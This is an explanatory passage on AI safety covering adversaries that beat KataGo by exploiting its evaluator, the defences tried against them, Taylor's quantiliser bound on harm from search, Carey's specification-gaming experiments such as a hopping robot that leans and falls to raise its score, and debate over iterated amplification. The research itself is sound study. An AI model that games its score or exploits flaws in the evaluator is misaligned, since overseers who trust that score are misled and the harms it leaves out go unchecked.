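Their earliest adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too soon. After the group gave KataGo a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. The group then trained another adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

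These are the ring-capturing adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the passing rule:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even so, search clearly reduces the problem without removing it.

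The adversary loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which this attack was under way. Within months, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used just 32 simulations per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move and 7 of 40 at 100,000.

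Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later defences, training a new adversary against each one.

| Defence | KataGo's simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
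| A different network design (vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries use some version of the ring. Another adversary found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations. It won less often when KataGo searched more. Tseng and colleagues conclude that known attacks are easy to stop, but that none of these defences stops a newly trained attack. The defences still made attacks harder. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 simulations, but in only 4% at 4,096.

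KataGo learned from games against itself, so its losses don't measure departure from a human imitation policy, but they bear indirectly on the third step of the argument. Training the adversary was itself a search against KataGo's network. It found play that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, much as best-of-n can find an answer that a reward model scores highly but a teacher would mark wrong. An evaluator can therefore be superhuman in ordinary games and still have errors that a search against it will find.

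KataGo became harder to beat when its own search used more simulations. The added simulations moved its choices further from those of the network alone, and also checked the network's evaluations against more of the game. Search can therefore make a policy safer when looking ahead reveals the evaluator's mistakes.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual strategies. Both groups trained their adversaries against self-play programs, so their results don't show whether a network trained on human games would have the same weakness. Novice players can easily learn to defend against the attack.

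### Quantilisers and the cost bound

Taylor's quantiliser limits how far a search can exploit an evaluator's errors, even if nobody knows what the errors are. It ranks the base policy's actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a chosen share q of the base policy's probability. It then samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.1-quantiliser, for example, samples from the highest-scoring 10% of the base policy's probability.

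No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than before. Call this maximum probability ratio k. If every action has a cost of zero or more that the score may leave out, then

expected cost after search = Σ search(a) · cost(a) ≤ Σ k · prior(a) · cost(a) = k × (expected cost of the base policy).

A 0.1-quantiliser causes at most ten times as much harm as the base policy on average, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times as much. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

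The proof works for any policy that makes no move more than k times as likely as the base policy does. For best-of-n, k is n. For a program that always plays a move with prior p, k is 1/p in that position. The table assumes a disaster that the base policy causes once in a million decisions.

| Policy | k | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Always playing a move with a prior of 50% | 2 | 2 in a million |
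| Best-of-16 | 16 | 16 in a million |
| 0.01-quantiliser | 100 | 100 in a million |
| Always playing a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

For language models, a developer can apply the same cap by drawing 160 outputs and returning one at random from the ten with the highest scores. This makes no output more than 16 times as likely as it was under the base policy. The method closely approximates a true quantiliser with q = 1/16. Such a quantiliser outscores a fresh output from the base policy 97% of the time, compared with 94% for best-of-16. Training a network to behave as a quantiliser without repeated sampling is harder. In the comments under a post by the research organisation Forethought, one of the post's authors calls this an open problem.

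A small KL divergence doesn't give the same protection. Suppose a search leaves a policy almost unchanged but raises the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand. KL(search‖prior) is then only 0.006 nats, and no test of move matching would reveal the change. Best-of-16 has a divergence of at most 1.84 nats, which by itself would allow a one-in-a-million disaster to happen about one time in six. But best-of-16 also can't multiply any probability by more than 16, so the chance of that disaster is at most 16 in a million.

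The exponential policy that piKL-hedge approaches also has a cap on how many times more likely a move can be than under the imitation policy. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the cap is exp(1/λ), which is about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. The PUCT rule's objective sets no comparable limit in advance.

### What the bound assumes

The bound counts only harm, and it fails if unscored benefits can offset harm in the base policy's average. Suppose that 99% of a person's possible actions bring an unscored benefit of 1 and the other 1% do unscored harm of 99. The base policy's net cost is zero, so the bound, which is 100 times that cost, is also zero. But if the evaluator ranks the harmful actions highest, a 0.01-quantiliser will choose only harmful actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when unscored effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only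 plain imitation has a guarantee.

An action also has to be equally harmful no matter who chooses it. An opponent that adapts to the searched policy, as KataGo's adversaries did, can make a previously harmless move harmful.

Even when the assumptions hold, using the bound requires knowing the base policy's expected cost. If a developer checks a million outputs and finds no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. Best-of-16 could raise that to 48 in a million, and best-of-10,000 to 3%. The bound then gives little assurance against a disaster that must not happen even once.

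Repeated choices loosen the bound much faster, because the probability ratios multiply. If search always picks a move that had a prior of 50%, the resulting sequence of forty moves is about a trillion times likelier than it was under the base policy. Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One way to avoid this is to rank complete plans or whole episodes, so that k applies once to everything the agent does.

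Carey used whole episodes in three simulated tasks where the score the agent tried to raise differed from the one that counted. For example, a hopping robot was supposed to stay up and move forward, but it was scored on leaning forward, so a reinforcement learning agent leaned and fell over. The quantilisers, networks trained to copy only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks.

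Copying the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat copying all of them in the hopping task, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in a driving task and in a pinball game, the only one of the three tasks where the theory offered a guarantee. The networks learned from between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations and copied them imperfectly, so these results are better evidence about the practical method than about the theorem.

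### People who think for longer

People also search when they read ahead in chess, and adding a light search made some chess and Go networks slightly better at predicting human moves. Search therefore doesn't in itself make a policy unsafe.

Christiano distinguishes searches by what they optimise. He proposes keeping AlphaGo Zero's training loop, in which the network learns from its own searches, but replacing MCTS with a process more like a person thinking for longer. The model would split a question into parts, answer each part and combine the answers. He argues that if the model starts out close enough to aligned, thinking longer "may make it both smarter and more aligned".

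The method became known as iterated amplification. In the version OpenAI describes, people break a task into pieces small enough for the current model, and the combined solutions become training data for the next one. OpenAI contrasts this with AlphaGo Zero's method, which reinforces an existing training signal. In Go, that signal is who won the game. A request for good advice has no such signal, so any error in how people divide the task or combine the answers can pass into the next model.

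In a reply to Christiano that MIRI published, Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the central assumption that a system made entirely of aligned parts must be aligned. His counterexample has people each carry out small steps of an advanced numerical method without understanding it. Even if they mean well, they can't tell whether the whole calculation serves a good or evil purpose. He asks for a narrower assumption that is true. A reader of Christiano's post raises a separate concern that the network may learn something unsafe while copying the amplified answers, even if the answers are fine.

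### Work that people can't do

Limiting how far a policy can depart from human behaviour also limits how useful it can be. If the base policy would produce a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantiliser produces it at most once in ten million. The same cap applies to very good actions and disastrous ones, and MIRI accepts that quantilisers give up some of the benefits of smarter-than-human AI along with some of the risks. A quantiliser with AlphaGo's values and a small k could not have played move 37 reliably.

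One response is to relax the limit only where the evaluator is reliable. A computer can check a formal proof exactly, so a very unusual proof is no more likely to be wrong than a familiar one, as long as the checker works and the theorem is the one people wanted. MIRI mentions Taylor's related idea of requiring low impact only within a restricted domain. The agent might then gain much of the benefit of full optimisation without a proportional rise in harm.

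Another approach is to control when the agent may depart from a trusted policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes an agent that, before each action, makes a pessimistic estimate of its total cost. The total includes the costs so far, the cost of the action and the expected cost of letting a prior policy act from then on. If the estimate reaches a fixed budget, the prior policy takes over for good. This keeps the expected total cost below the budget, however unlikely the agent's earlier actions were under the prior policy.

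This allows more freedom than a cap on probability ratios, but the developer has to specify the costs in advance, and the set of possible models of the environment has to include the true one. The quantiliser's bound requires neither, and it covers even costs that nobody has thought to specify.
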